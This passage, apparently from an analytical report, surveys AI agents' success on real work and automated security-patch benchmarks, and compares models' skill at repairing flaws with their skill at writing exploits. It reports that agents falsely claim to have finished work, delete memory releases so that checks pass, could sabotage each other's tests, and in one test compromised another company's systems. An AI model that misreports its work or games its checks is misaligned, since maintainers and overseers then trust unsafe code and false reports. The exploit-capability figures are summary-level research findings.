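METR's update also included work that a computer can't easily score, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The difference is probably due to training. Developers can improve a model at coding by having it attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check, but this is much harder when nobody can define a good answer in advance.

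### Success rates on real work

METR's tasks are better specified than most paid work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and that someone who knows the code might need far less.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates the share of assignments from OpenAI researchers that the company's agents completed without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

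Success varied widely with the type of work, and agents were weakest at some of the work that most resembles serious software engineering. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

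OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers have learned to avoid assigning hopeless tasks, success rates will rise even if the agents don't improve. But people also tend to try harder tasks as their tools improve, which could lower success rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some researchers complained of low-quality output that needed close review. Even so, 27 of 28 preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model over working with both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

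In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Naam is right that the gap is large, but the 80% threshold makes it look larger. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two October rates, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, close to Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. This is a rough calculation from two points, but it suggests that success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer, with agents failing at many short jobs but still finishing a fair number of long ones.

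Two hours is still only about a sixth of the roughly 12 hours that *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February. Familiarity with the code could explain much of this gap. Naam says an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, two hours of that person's time could be worth as much as 20 hours of an outsider's. The rest of the gap may come from vague instructions, broken tools and goals that no test measures. A volunteer who maintains a small program will have some of these problems too, so OpenAI's rates are probably a better guide than METR's horizon to how an agent will handle a bug in that program.

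### Why an automatic check matters

A large job may suit an agent better than a small one if a computer can check each step. One example is a port, the translation of a whole program from one programming language into another. The new program should do whatever the old one did, so nobody has to decide what features users want, and when an instruction is unclear, the agent can look at how the old code behaves. If the old program's tests check only its output, they work equally well on the new version. The agent can then translate a piece, run the tests, read the failures and try again many times without asking a person whether the result is right.

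Most programming jobs don't come with a finished program to copy, and automatic tests rarely cover everything that matters. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests alone. A port also preserves the old program's mistakes unless a test catches them. A faithful port of the kettle shop would still accept negative orders, and it would pass every existing test.

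### More work by agents, but people still have to check it

TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on agents in October, up from $1,500 in September. Infobae reports that agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days for each researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

Researchers can now test an experimental tool in a day instead of several. OpenAI's counts of research activity rose, but TechRadar points out that this doesn't establish that science is moving faster. People still have to supervise the agents closely, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

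Ordinary software has the same bottleneck, because people have to review new code, combine it with other changes and decide whether it is ready before release. Faster coding does little to speed up these steps, and reviewers with more changes to read may miss more problems. A missed vulnerability may stay in the code for years, unlike a broken checkout page in an online shop, which would be fixed within a day.

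Even if a model writes a security fix quickly, the fix won't protect anyone until a maintainer has reviewed and released it and users have installed the new version.

### False reports of finished work

Reviewers save time if they can believe what an agent tells them about its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test in which OpenAI gave its models coding tasks and counted how often the final message was misleading. Examples include claiming to have completed an action or checked a result when the model had not, misreporting which tools it had, and saying that work was continuing in the background when it wasn't.

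With both models set to reason for as long as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as its successor, Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a question that called for a web search but made the search tool unavailable. Sol's final message omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra's.

These ratios show a real improvement between two models, but a user can't work out from them how often to expect a false report. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, so the rates should be higher than in normal use. It also left out the instructions its products normally give the model to discourage dishonesty. OpenAI treats the results as a possible sign of a broader tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other concerns, which could also lead an agent to cheat on a task or exceed its limits.

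An agent's false claim to have fixed a bug does more harm in security than elsewhere. If a button is still broken, the next person to click it finds out. But if the kettle shop still accepts orders for a negative number of kettles, honest customers won't notice, because they never place such orders. The owner closes the bug report and stops looking, and the first person to discover the mistake may be someone who uses it to cheat the shop.

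## How well models repair security flaws

A repair agent's usefulness depends on how sound its patches are, because a false report of a finished repair does the most harm when nobody checks it. On one set of real vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 23% to 89% in about a year. On another set, where researchers checked the patches much more strictly, the strongest agents succeeded only about half the time. Agents can now draft a plausible patch for most known flaws, but the usual automatic checks often fail to distinguish sound patches from bad ones.

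### How an agent repairs a flaw

PatchAgent, a repair system from 2025, works roughly as a human developer would. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *PATCHAGENT*, designed it for a common situation, in which a maintainer has the source code, a description of the flaw, one input that triggers it and a set of tests for the program's normal functions. A full repair then has seven steps:

1. Reproduce the failure by running the program on the triggering input. A sanitizer, which is a tool that watches for memory errors, reports where the program went wrong.
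2. Locate the cause. The model reads the code near the crash and looks up the functions and variables it finds there.
3. Draft a patch.
4. Apply the patch and compile the program, which exposes invalid code.
5. Rerun the triggering input to see whether the failure still happens.
6. Run the regression tests, which check that the program still does what it did before.
7. Review the patch. A maintainer reads it and decides whether to accept it.

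PatchAgent receives the sanitizer's report and handles steps 2 to 6. If a patch fails a check, the model receives the reason and either revises the patch or reads more code. This repeats until a patch passes or the budget runs out.

Locating the cause is hard because a program can crash far from the mistake. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the sanitizer reported a crash in one function, but the mistake was a missing check in another function that wasn't in the report's list of active functions. A basic agent with the same tools read only a few lines at a time, guessed at the cause and put a check in the wrong place. When the researchers restarted it, it wrote similar patches again. PatchAgent therefore fetches related definitions automatically, shows the model longer stretches of code than it requests, and shows it which patches have already failed.

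Models also passed the checks without repairing the flaw. Some flaws occur when a program keeps using memory after releasing it. A model can stop the sanitizer from reporting such a flaw by deleting the instruction that releases the memory, but the program then uses up more and more memory as it runs. PatchAgent checks for new leaks of this kind and rejects patches that introduce them.

PatchAgent, using models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, repaired 92% of 178 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The score is very high for such old models, partly because they had a lot of help, including an input that triggered the flaw and a report of where the program crashed. To count as a success, a repair also only had to stop that input from triggering the flaw and pass the functional tests.

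### Three patches for one flaw

A patch can meet that definition and still be wrong. Suppose a program receives short messages, each starting with a number that gives its length. The program copies that many bytes into a space that holds 10, but the programmer forgot to check the number first. If the number is 64, the program writes 54 bytes past the end of the space and overwrites whatever else is stored there. This may crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. Someone reports the flaw and attaches a 64-byte message as proof.

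Patch A rejects messages with a stated length of exactly 64. Patch B removes the feature, so the program ignores every message. Patch C rejects any message with a stated length above 10. The maintainer could try four messages on each patched version.

| Test message | What the program should do | Patch A: rejects only 64 | Patch B: removes the feature | Patch C: checks every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
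| 64 bytes, from the report | Refuse it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 11 bytes | Refuse it | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 5 bytes | Store it | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 10 bytes | Store it | Pass | Fail | Pass |

A maintainer who only reruns the reported message will accept all three patches. Ordinary regression tests, such as the 5-byte and 10-byte messages, reveal the fault in patch B but not the one in patch A. Only the 11-byte message reveals the fault in patch A, and the person who reported the flaw had no reason to send it. Even patch C may be incomplete, because another part of the program might copy the same messages into a second small space without checking them.

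*SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, sets three conditions for an effective patch. The patch must fix the flaw, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve the program's existing behavior. Patch A fails the first condition and patch B fails the third. The four messages barely test the second.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch may still leave a flaw reachable by another route even if it passes when developers rerun the reported input, run the project's tests and try many random variations on the input. An expert who works out the underlying cause can usually tell whether the flaw remains, but this takes too much labour for the number of flaws now waiting for repair.

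Agents do write patches like patch A. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler should have started bundling a call's arguments together at 13, but the code compared the count with 14, and the program crashed later in a different component. The human developers corrected the compiler. The agent added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the reported crash but left similar operations vulnerable. Some inputs also still produced wrong answers without any error message.

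When Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 repair tasks, 81% of its patches changed a function listed in the crash report. In 92 of the tasks, the human developers had made their fix outside those functions, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks changed a listed function anyway. This suggests that agents often treat the place where a program crashed as the place to fix, though it doesn't prove that each of those patches was wrong, since a flaw can have more than one good repair.

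### What newer systems add

Two systems from October 2026 try to address this weakness, one by diagnosing the flaw more carefully before patching it and the other by attacking the patch afterwards.

*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its system only a written description of the flaw and the project's code. Three agents investigate separately. One traces whether input from an attacker can reach the suspect code. Another builds a test that reproduces the failure. The third works out which inputs the repaired program must block and which it must still accept. In the message example, it would have to find the boundary between 10 and 11.

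A reviewing agent then checks that all the findings concern the same flaw, partly by rerunning the reproduction. It is not allowed to treat agreement among the agents as evidence, or to confirm a claim that rests only on the original report. If something is missing, it sends the responsible agent back to look again. Once the diagnosis passes, another agent writes a patch and tests it on forbidden inputs, variants of them and legitimate inputs, much like the cases in the table above. A final reviewer sees the patch and the test results, but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it.

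These checks help, though less with a stronger model. With GLM-5.2, EviRepair repaired 73% of the flaws in a benchmark called PatchEval, and a version with one agent doing the whole job repaired 61%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the strongest model in the study, EviRepair repaired 89%, but an ordinary coding agent called OpenCode repaired 88% with the same model. EviRepair repaired none of the flaws whose official fix changed four or more files, but there were very few of these. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, also found that repairs were most trustworthy when a model worked on a single file and least trustworthy when it worked on a whole project.

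*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) adds another round of testing after a patch has passed. One agent writes an exploit for the reported flaw, and a second patches the program until that exploit fails. The first agent then looks for a different exploit that gets past the patch, and each one it finds becomes another test for the next version. The search ends when the agent finds nothing more or after four rounds.

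Each agent could cheat, the attacker by weakening the program and the patcher by deleting the exploits. A separate control program therefore undoes any such edits, runs the exploits and determines which agent succeeded. If a run breaks for an unrelated reason, such as a timeout, neither agent gets credit, because a broken test could otherwise look like a successful repair.

In tests on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, there were 41 runs in which the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. A system that stopped after the usual check would have accepted all 41 patches. In four runs the agent was still finding new exploits in the last round, so a longer search would probably have found more.

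Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final patches against exploits that people had written separately and that neither agent had seen. Each flaw had at least one exploit that the project's official fix blocks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, an agent that made a single attempt blocked an average of 78% of these exploits, and the full system blocked 85%. For 40 of the flaws, the researchers also had exploits that still worked after the official fix. The single-attempt agent blocked an average of 42% of these, and the full system blocked 63%. Most of the measurable gain came from the repeated attacks. The full system cost $2.09 per flaw instead of $0.45, which is still very little compared with the cost of a developer's time. It also needs a model that doesn't refuse to write exploits for defenders.

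### Scores on the main benchmarks

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the first studies of language models repairing security flaws, by Pearce and colleagues, found near-perfect success on artificial flaws but much weaker results on real ones. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automatic systems that find and patch flaws. Shen and colleagues count 63 flaws in the contest, 40 in C and 23 in Java, all written specially by people so that models couldn't have memorised the fixes. A team that included some of PatchAgent's developers adapted parts of PatchAgent and reached the finals.

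Shen and colleagues cite a study of patches by Team Atlanta, one of the contest's competitors, and by Claude Code. In that study, between 16% and 38% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. These results come from older systems, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

PatchEval gives the clearest view of progress since then. Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs, and built a working test environment for 230 of them. A security test counts only if it fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the officially repaired one. A successful patch must pass the security test and any suitable tests of the project's normal operation. In the first results, from November 2025, each system was told which functions were vulnerable and had one attempt at each flaw. The best system repaired 53 of the 230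 flaws, or 23%. Together the systems repaired 98, but only five flaws were repaired by every system.

By October 2026, EviRepair repaired an average of 79% of the same 230 flaws across three models, and its best result was 89%. OpenAI's Codex, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and no special repair system, repaired 78%. These agents had to find the vulnerable code themselves, unlike the systems of 2025. But they could work on each flaw for up to five hours, and newer models may have seen some of the official fixes in training.

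*ExploreRepair* (2026), a paper on another repair system, finds that only 176 of the 230 flaws used in PatchEval come with both a security test and functional tests. On the other 54, a patch that removes the vulnerable feature might pass.

*ExploreRepair* reports two rates to separate patches that only stop the exploit from patches that also keep the program working. If N is the number of flaws, P the number of patches that pass the security test, and S the number that also pass the functional tests, then:

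Repair success rate = S / N

Overfitting rate = (P − S) / N

In the 2025 results, for example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 53 patches that stopped the exploit, and 41 of them also passed the functional tests. Its repair success rate was therefore 41/230, or 18%, and its overfitting rate was 12/230, or 5%. The overfitting rate would include patch B from the message example but not patch A, which breaks nothing and still leaves the program open to an 11-byte message.

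Some of the lowest scores come from studies that gave a model little help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*VulnRepairEval*, 2025) gave 12 models the vulnerable files from 23 Python flaws and asked them to find and fix each flaw. The best model repaired five, or 22%, and the average was about 7%. Most failures began with a wrong guess about where the flaw was. The low scores come from the difficulty of the task rather than the strictness of the check. Wang and colleagues call their test strict because the original exploit must fail on the patched program, but that rule alone would accept all three patches in the message example.

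In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong when models patch security flaws. A model in Google's Gemini Flash series (the paper gives its version as both 2.0 and 3.0) wrote five patches for each of 64 Java flaws in the Vul4J collection. One attempt failed for technical reasons, leaving 319 patches.

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and working | 79 | 24.8% |
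| Still vulnerable, and breaks functional tests | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Still vulnerable, but passes functional tests | 33 | 10.3% |
| Secure, but breaks functional tests | 1 | 0.3% |

Al-Maamari worries most about the 33 patches that passed the functional tests but left the flaw in place, because a project without a security test would probably accept them. They were especially common for permission flaws, where they made up 35% of patches. The model fixed 45% of infinite loops but none of the failures to check input properly, perhaps because an infinite loop can be recognised from the code alone, while deciding which inputs a program should accept depends on what the program is for.

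Al-Maamari also concludes that revising a failed patch is unlikely to help, since almost no patches came close to success. That conclusion is too strong, because the security test gives only a pass or a fail. A patch that closes nine of ten routes to a flaw gets the same zero as one that closes none. Iranmanesh and colleagues improved many patches by showing the agent exactly how they failed.

Pinheiro tested more recent models in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), using a benchmark of 20 Python flaws called CVE-Bench. Agents had 20 turns to repair each flaw and could run the project's tests. A hidden security test then checked the repair. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 50% overall and 60% when it had the full security advisory. These scores include a correction from May, when Pinheiro found that five of the hidden tests had rejected valid repairs.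 Fixing those tests raised each model's score by three to seven points. Because the sample is small, a standard 95% interval around 12 successes out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%.

Many failures came more from bad decisions than from a lack of knowledge. In one run, GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn, where a two-line check would have solved the problem, but it decided the code it needed must be elsewhere and spent its remaining turns looking for it. In another case, GPT-5.4-mini found the right file and tightened a rule that was too loose, but it was the wrong rule. All the tests available to the model passed. Pinheiro considers this the most dangerous kind of failure, because the user has no sign that the flaw is still there.

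An unrelated benchmark is also called CVE-Bench. Wei and colleagues list it as a set of 509 flaws in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP programs, so its scores can't be compared with Pinheiro's. CWE-Bench is a separate benchmark, named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model offered only to vetted defenders, repaired 47.2% of the flaws in CWE-Bench on its first attempt, against 47.8% for a leading model that Google doesn't name. An outside company, Collinear, ran the test. Later models do much better on what appears to be the same benchmark. Google DeepMind lists 71% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 68% for GPT-6 Astra and 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a second version of the test, it lists 70.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, 67.1% for Opus 5.5 and 66.0% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google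 presents these scores without explaining what a patch must do to pass, so they are better evidence that models are improving than that their patches are reliable.

### Why the scores differ so much

Repair scores from the same year can be as far apart as 92% and 22%, so a single score is weak evidence of how well models repair security flaws. The main benchmarks differ in several ways.

| Benchmark | Flaws | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best result |
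|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent's test set, 2025 | 178, in C and C++ | Triggering input and crash report | Input no longer works; functional tests pass | 92% |
| VulnRepairEval, 2025 | 23, in Python | Vulnerable files | Original exploit fails | 22% |
| PatchEval, 2025 results | 230, in Go, JavaScript and Python | Description and vulnerable functions | Security and functional tests pass | 23% |
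| Vul4J study, 2026 | 64, in Java | Vulnerable code and type of flaw | Code compiles; security and functional tests pass | 25% of patches |
| Pinheiro's CVE-Bench, 2026 | 20, in Python | Project and full advisory | Hidden security test and regression tests pass | 60% |
| PatchEval, October 2026 results | 230, as above | Project and description | Hidden tests pass | 89% |

Much of the rise on PatchEval must come from better models, because the agents of 2026 did far better with less help in finding the flaw. Most published percentages for models from 2025 or earlier therefore underestimate what a maintainer could get today. But a bigger model isn't always worth the price. In Pinheiro's test, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as GPT-5.5 at a twelfth of the cost. GPT-5.5 spent more turns reading and sometimes ran out of turns before it changed anything, so a higher limit might have favoured it.

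Running a model as an agent also helps less reliably than one might expect. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the most restrictive arrangement, in which each model saw only one vulnerable function and had one try. An agent can also explore the project and test its own work. In Wei and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 52 flaws by itself and 53 as part of the coding agent SWE-agent, which used about 50 times as much text. In that comparison, the agent already knew which functions to fix and got no feedback from the security test. In EviRepair, where agents have to find the flaw and build their own tests, dividing the work among several agents added 12 percentage points with GLM-5.2.

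Information about a flaw's location helps a model most. PatchAgent had a crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to find an unspecified problem given only the file. Pinheiro deliberately varied the information. GPT-5.5 repaired 12 of the 20 flaws when given the full advisory, 8 when given what an attacker could do but not where the flaw was, and 10 when given the location but only a hint of the problem. GPT-5.4-nano repaired 11 without the advisory's directions and 10 with them. With so few flaws, such small differences could easily be chance.

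How strictly patches are tested is the one factor researchers have isolated well, since they can apply weak and strong tests to the same patches. Shen and colleagues did this with 11 agents, including the top three from the DARPA contest, on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They began with the usual check, which reruns a single input that triggers the flaw. Next they tried other inputs that caused the same failure. Finally, they ran harmless inputs and the project's own tests, and required the program to behave as it did with a carefully checked reference patch.

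The three best agents passed the single-input check on more than 97% of the flaws. With several triggering inputs, their scores fell to between 75% and 82%. When the patched program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs, they solved about half. Across all 11 agents, the success rate on the single-input check was 1.83 times the rate on the full set of tests. Giving the agents more money to spend didn't close the gap, and 67 of the 213 tasks remained unsolved by any agent.

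Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions in the crash report, so half is probably too low an estimate for ordinary flaws. The drop from 97% is still a serious problem for anyone relying on the simpler check, because it came from testing the same patches differently.

Iranmanesh and colleagues got a similar result when they applied their own exploits to patches from other systems. LoopRepair, an earlier repair agent, was reported to have patched 30 of 40 flaws. They could score 39 of the 40, and only 10 of LoopRepair's patches blocked every exploit that the official fix blocks. PatchAgent did better. On the 16 flaws it shared with P2Patch, it blocked an average of 84% of the exploits that the official fix blocks. But on the six of those flaws where the official fix had left gaps, it blocked only 17% of the exploits that got past that fix.

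Models may also score higher on public flaws because they remember the published fixes. Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches with the fixes that developers published, and found that about a quarter were extremely similar. Two programmers might well write the same patch for a simple flaw independently, so the similarity doesn't prove copying. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding lines, so that an agent couldn't simply repeat the published fix.

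### What would justify skipping review

It is fairer to compare models' patches with human patches than with perfect ones. *SoK* cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. Some defects last for years. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use, tried to stop it from writing files outside a chosen folder. Their check compared folder names as text, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. They didn't correct it for more than nine years.

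A convincing trial would compare agents' patches with human patches for the same flaws. The flaws would have to be newer than the models' training data and chosen at random from reports, including those with no ready-made test. People who had seen neither set of patches would write the exploits and the tests of normal behaviour. Projects would then use the patches long enough to find problems that the tests had missed.

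The trial would also have to be large. If testers find no defects in n patches, they can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below roughly 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 defect-free patches. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports a system that passed a three-part check on all 23 of its patches. The exploit worked on the original program, failed after the patch and worked again when the researchers removed the patch. Even if that check could detect every defect, 23 successes would still be compatible with a defect rate of 12%. But it tests only the known exploit, so patches A and B from the message example would both pass. The researchers call the system a prototype and say that judging a patch often requires human review.

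Human reviewers still catch faults that automatic checks miss. In the P2Patch study, two people examined each patch that had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which model had written it. They looked for changes that broke features, weakened security or interfered with the tests. They rejected one of 99 patches from Claude Haiku 4.5 but 26 of 92 from GPT-5.6-luna. A maintainer who stopped reviewing patches after good results with the first model would have accepted many bad ones from the second.

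Of the 98 Haiku patches that the reviewers accepted, 22 left open at least one attack that the official fix blocks. A quick reading for suspicious changes can't replace an expert's search for the underlying cause or a new attempt to break the patch. A maintainer with little time would probably do better to run an attacking agent first and then read the patches it fails to break than to rely on either method alone.

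Developers could reasonably trust some repairs sooner than others. Fixing a missing length check in a single file means enforcing a clear rule, and developers may be able to prove mathematically that the program now obeys it. Flaws in permissions are harder to fix because someone must first decide who should be allowed to do what, and the code may not show this. Al-Maamari recommends that reviewers concentrate on permissions and input checks, where the patches in that study were especially unreliable. A project could start by automatically accepting one narrow kind of patch, if it kept checking a random sample and resumed full review whenever it changed the model.

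## How far skill at repair is also skill at attack

To repair a flaw or attack through it, someone must first read the code, find the mistake and produce an input that triggers it. The repairer must then close every route to the flaw while keeping the rest of the program working. The attacker needs only one route and doesn't have to keep the program working, but may have to get past defences that the developers built to contain such mistakes.

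How much repair and attack differ depends on the flaw. In the kettle shop example, the order that reveals the mistake is already the attack, and many permission flaws are similar. With a memory error in a modern browser, an input that crashes the program is only the first step of an attack. A model's skill at repair and attack could therefore be about equal for one kind of flaw and very unequal for another.

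### The same agents on the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared the two skills directly, using 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had carried a bounty, ranging from $10 to $30,485. Eight agents were each given a description of every flaw, with up to three attempts to exploit it and three to patch it. An exploit counted if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one. A patch counted if it stopped the researchers' own exploit and the system still passed its tests and health checks.

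| Agent | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent with o3 | 37.5% | 35% |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% |
| Simple agent with GPT-4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 45% |
| Simple agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50% |

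The three commercial coding agents look much better at defence than at attack, but the simple agents that the researchers built show no consistent gap. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex, a commercial agent, and 35% when run in a simple agent, while its exploit score was only ten points higher in Codex. Most of the gap therefore came from the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing files help with patches more than with exploits. The simple agents also had tighter limits on how long they could work.

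Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. Codex refused 14% of the time with o3 and 11% with o4-mini, while the other agents almost never refused. A refused exploit counts as a failed one. Each patch also had to stop only one known exploit. Dividing the 90% patch score by 1.83, the ratio Shen and colleagues found between lenient and strict checks, gives 49%, about the same as o3's exploit score in Codex. That correction is probably too large, because BountyBench also checks that the program still works, but it shows how easily a lenient test of patches can make defenders appear to have an advantage.

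The agents, which used models from early 2025, did worst when they had to find a flaw without a description of it, a task that attackers and defenders share. The best agent succeeded on 12.5% of attempted tasks, and two never succeeded.

### From triggering a flaw to exploiting it

Later tests separate the work that repair and attack share from the work only an attacker needs. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the shared part on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in the engines that run web pages' code in Chrome and Firefox. Each agent received the source code, the files to examine and the type of flaw, and had 90 minutes to write an input that triggered the flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 201 (58%), and GLM-5, a freely downloadable model, on 13.

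Those scores depend on the test conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 flaws but often ran out of time. In the runs it finished, it solved a larger share than GPT-5.5 on all three programs. In earlier runs with internet access, some agents looked up the official fix or the original triggering input, so the reported Linux results for OpenAI's models come from offline runs. Even a full score would show only that a model can make these programs fail in the expected way, which is necessary both to check a repair and to begin an attack.

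*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where that test stops. Agents received an input that already triggered a flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working exploit that made the target run unauthorised code. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs as well as the Linux kernel and Chrome's V8 engine. The researchers first switched off several standard defences, then switched them on and retested each agent on the tasks it had solved. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

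| Model | Triggered the flaw (SEC-bench Pro, 344 flaws) | Wrote a working exploit (ExploitGym, 898 flaws) | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not tested | 157 (17%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (58%) | 120 (13%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 134 (39%) | 54 (6%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 (31%) | 15 (2%) | 0 |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two sets contain different flaws and some in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit. But the drop from triggering flaws to exploiting them is steep, and steepest for the weakest model. Opus 4.6 triggered about half as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but exploited only an eighth as many.

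ExploitGym's main score understates what an attacker could do, because it counts only exploits of the assigned flaw. The agents often exploited a different one. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of the 226 cases where it gained unauthorised control, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Those exploits don't help a maintainer judge how serious the assigned bug is, but any of them would serve an attacker. The time limit also held Mythos Preview back. It was still solving new tasks when the researchers let it run for six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes.

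*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades agents on 16 achievements to find out where models get stuck, from reaching the faulty code, through triggering the flaw and gaining partial control of memory, to making the program run the attacker's own code. All 41 flaws are in the JavaScript engine V8, with its normal defences on. Eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and often triggered a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the engine's internal barrier, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code.

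Every agent in that test had the official patch, but most models still couldn't build the attack. In May 2026, then, understanding a fix was not enough to exploit a hardened program.

### How Astra narrowed the gap

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without help. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in tests where OpenAI's experts supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra broke into a browser build in 29 hours. OpenAI then found that this build lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It broke into a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. Afterwards OpenAI asked Astra to write patches for the flaws it had found.

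Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published it. The benchmark counts the best of five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks for running the attacker's code. Astra therefore did this at least once on every task, but the score doesn't show how reliably it can do so. In one task, Astra failed with the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same old version and used that instead.

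OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the old flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra ran its own code much more often than Sol on this version, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post based on OpenAI's figures, puts Astra's score at 39%. If that figure is right, it is a much better guide than 100% to what Astra can do with a newly published flaw. Both versions test only the engine, and an attacker who controls the engine may still have to get past the browser's other defences.

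On ExploitGym, Astra again did better than Sol. OpenAI used a revised version that covers 869 flaws and keeps agents offline, a sensible precaution after agents in an earlier run compromised another company's systems. The revised test had no time limit but capped how much text a model could produce, so its results aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

Outside testers found Astra much better than Sol at attacking real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, agents received a goal, such as reading protected data, on real software or hardware with no planted flaw. Astra achieved 86 of 226 goals and Sol 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, which may explain part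 of the difference. Irregular's hardest targets may also be better protected.

Irregular's smaller tests weakly suggest that attack involves more than one skill. Between Sol and Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Defenders have little use for evasion, while the skills that improved more are more widely useful. The tests included only 22 challenges across three areas, so this pattern may not hold on a larger test.

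### Attacks on whole networks

Breaking into an organisation usually takes more than one exploit. An intruder has to explore the network, obtain passwords and move from machine to machine, and very little of this resembles repairing code. AISI measures both individual skills and complete attacks.

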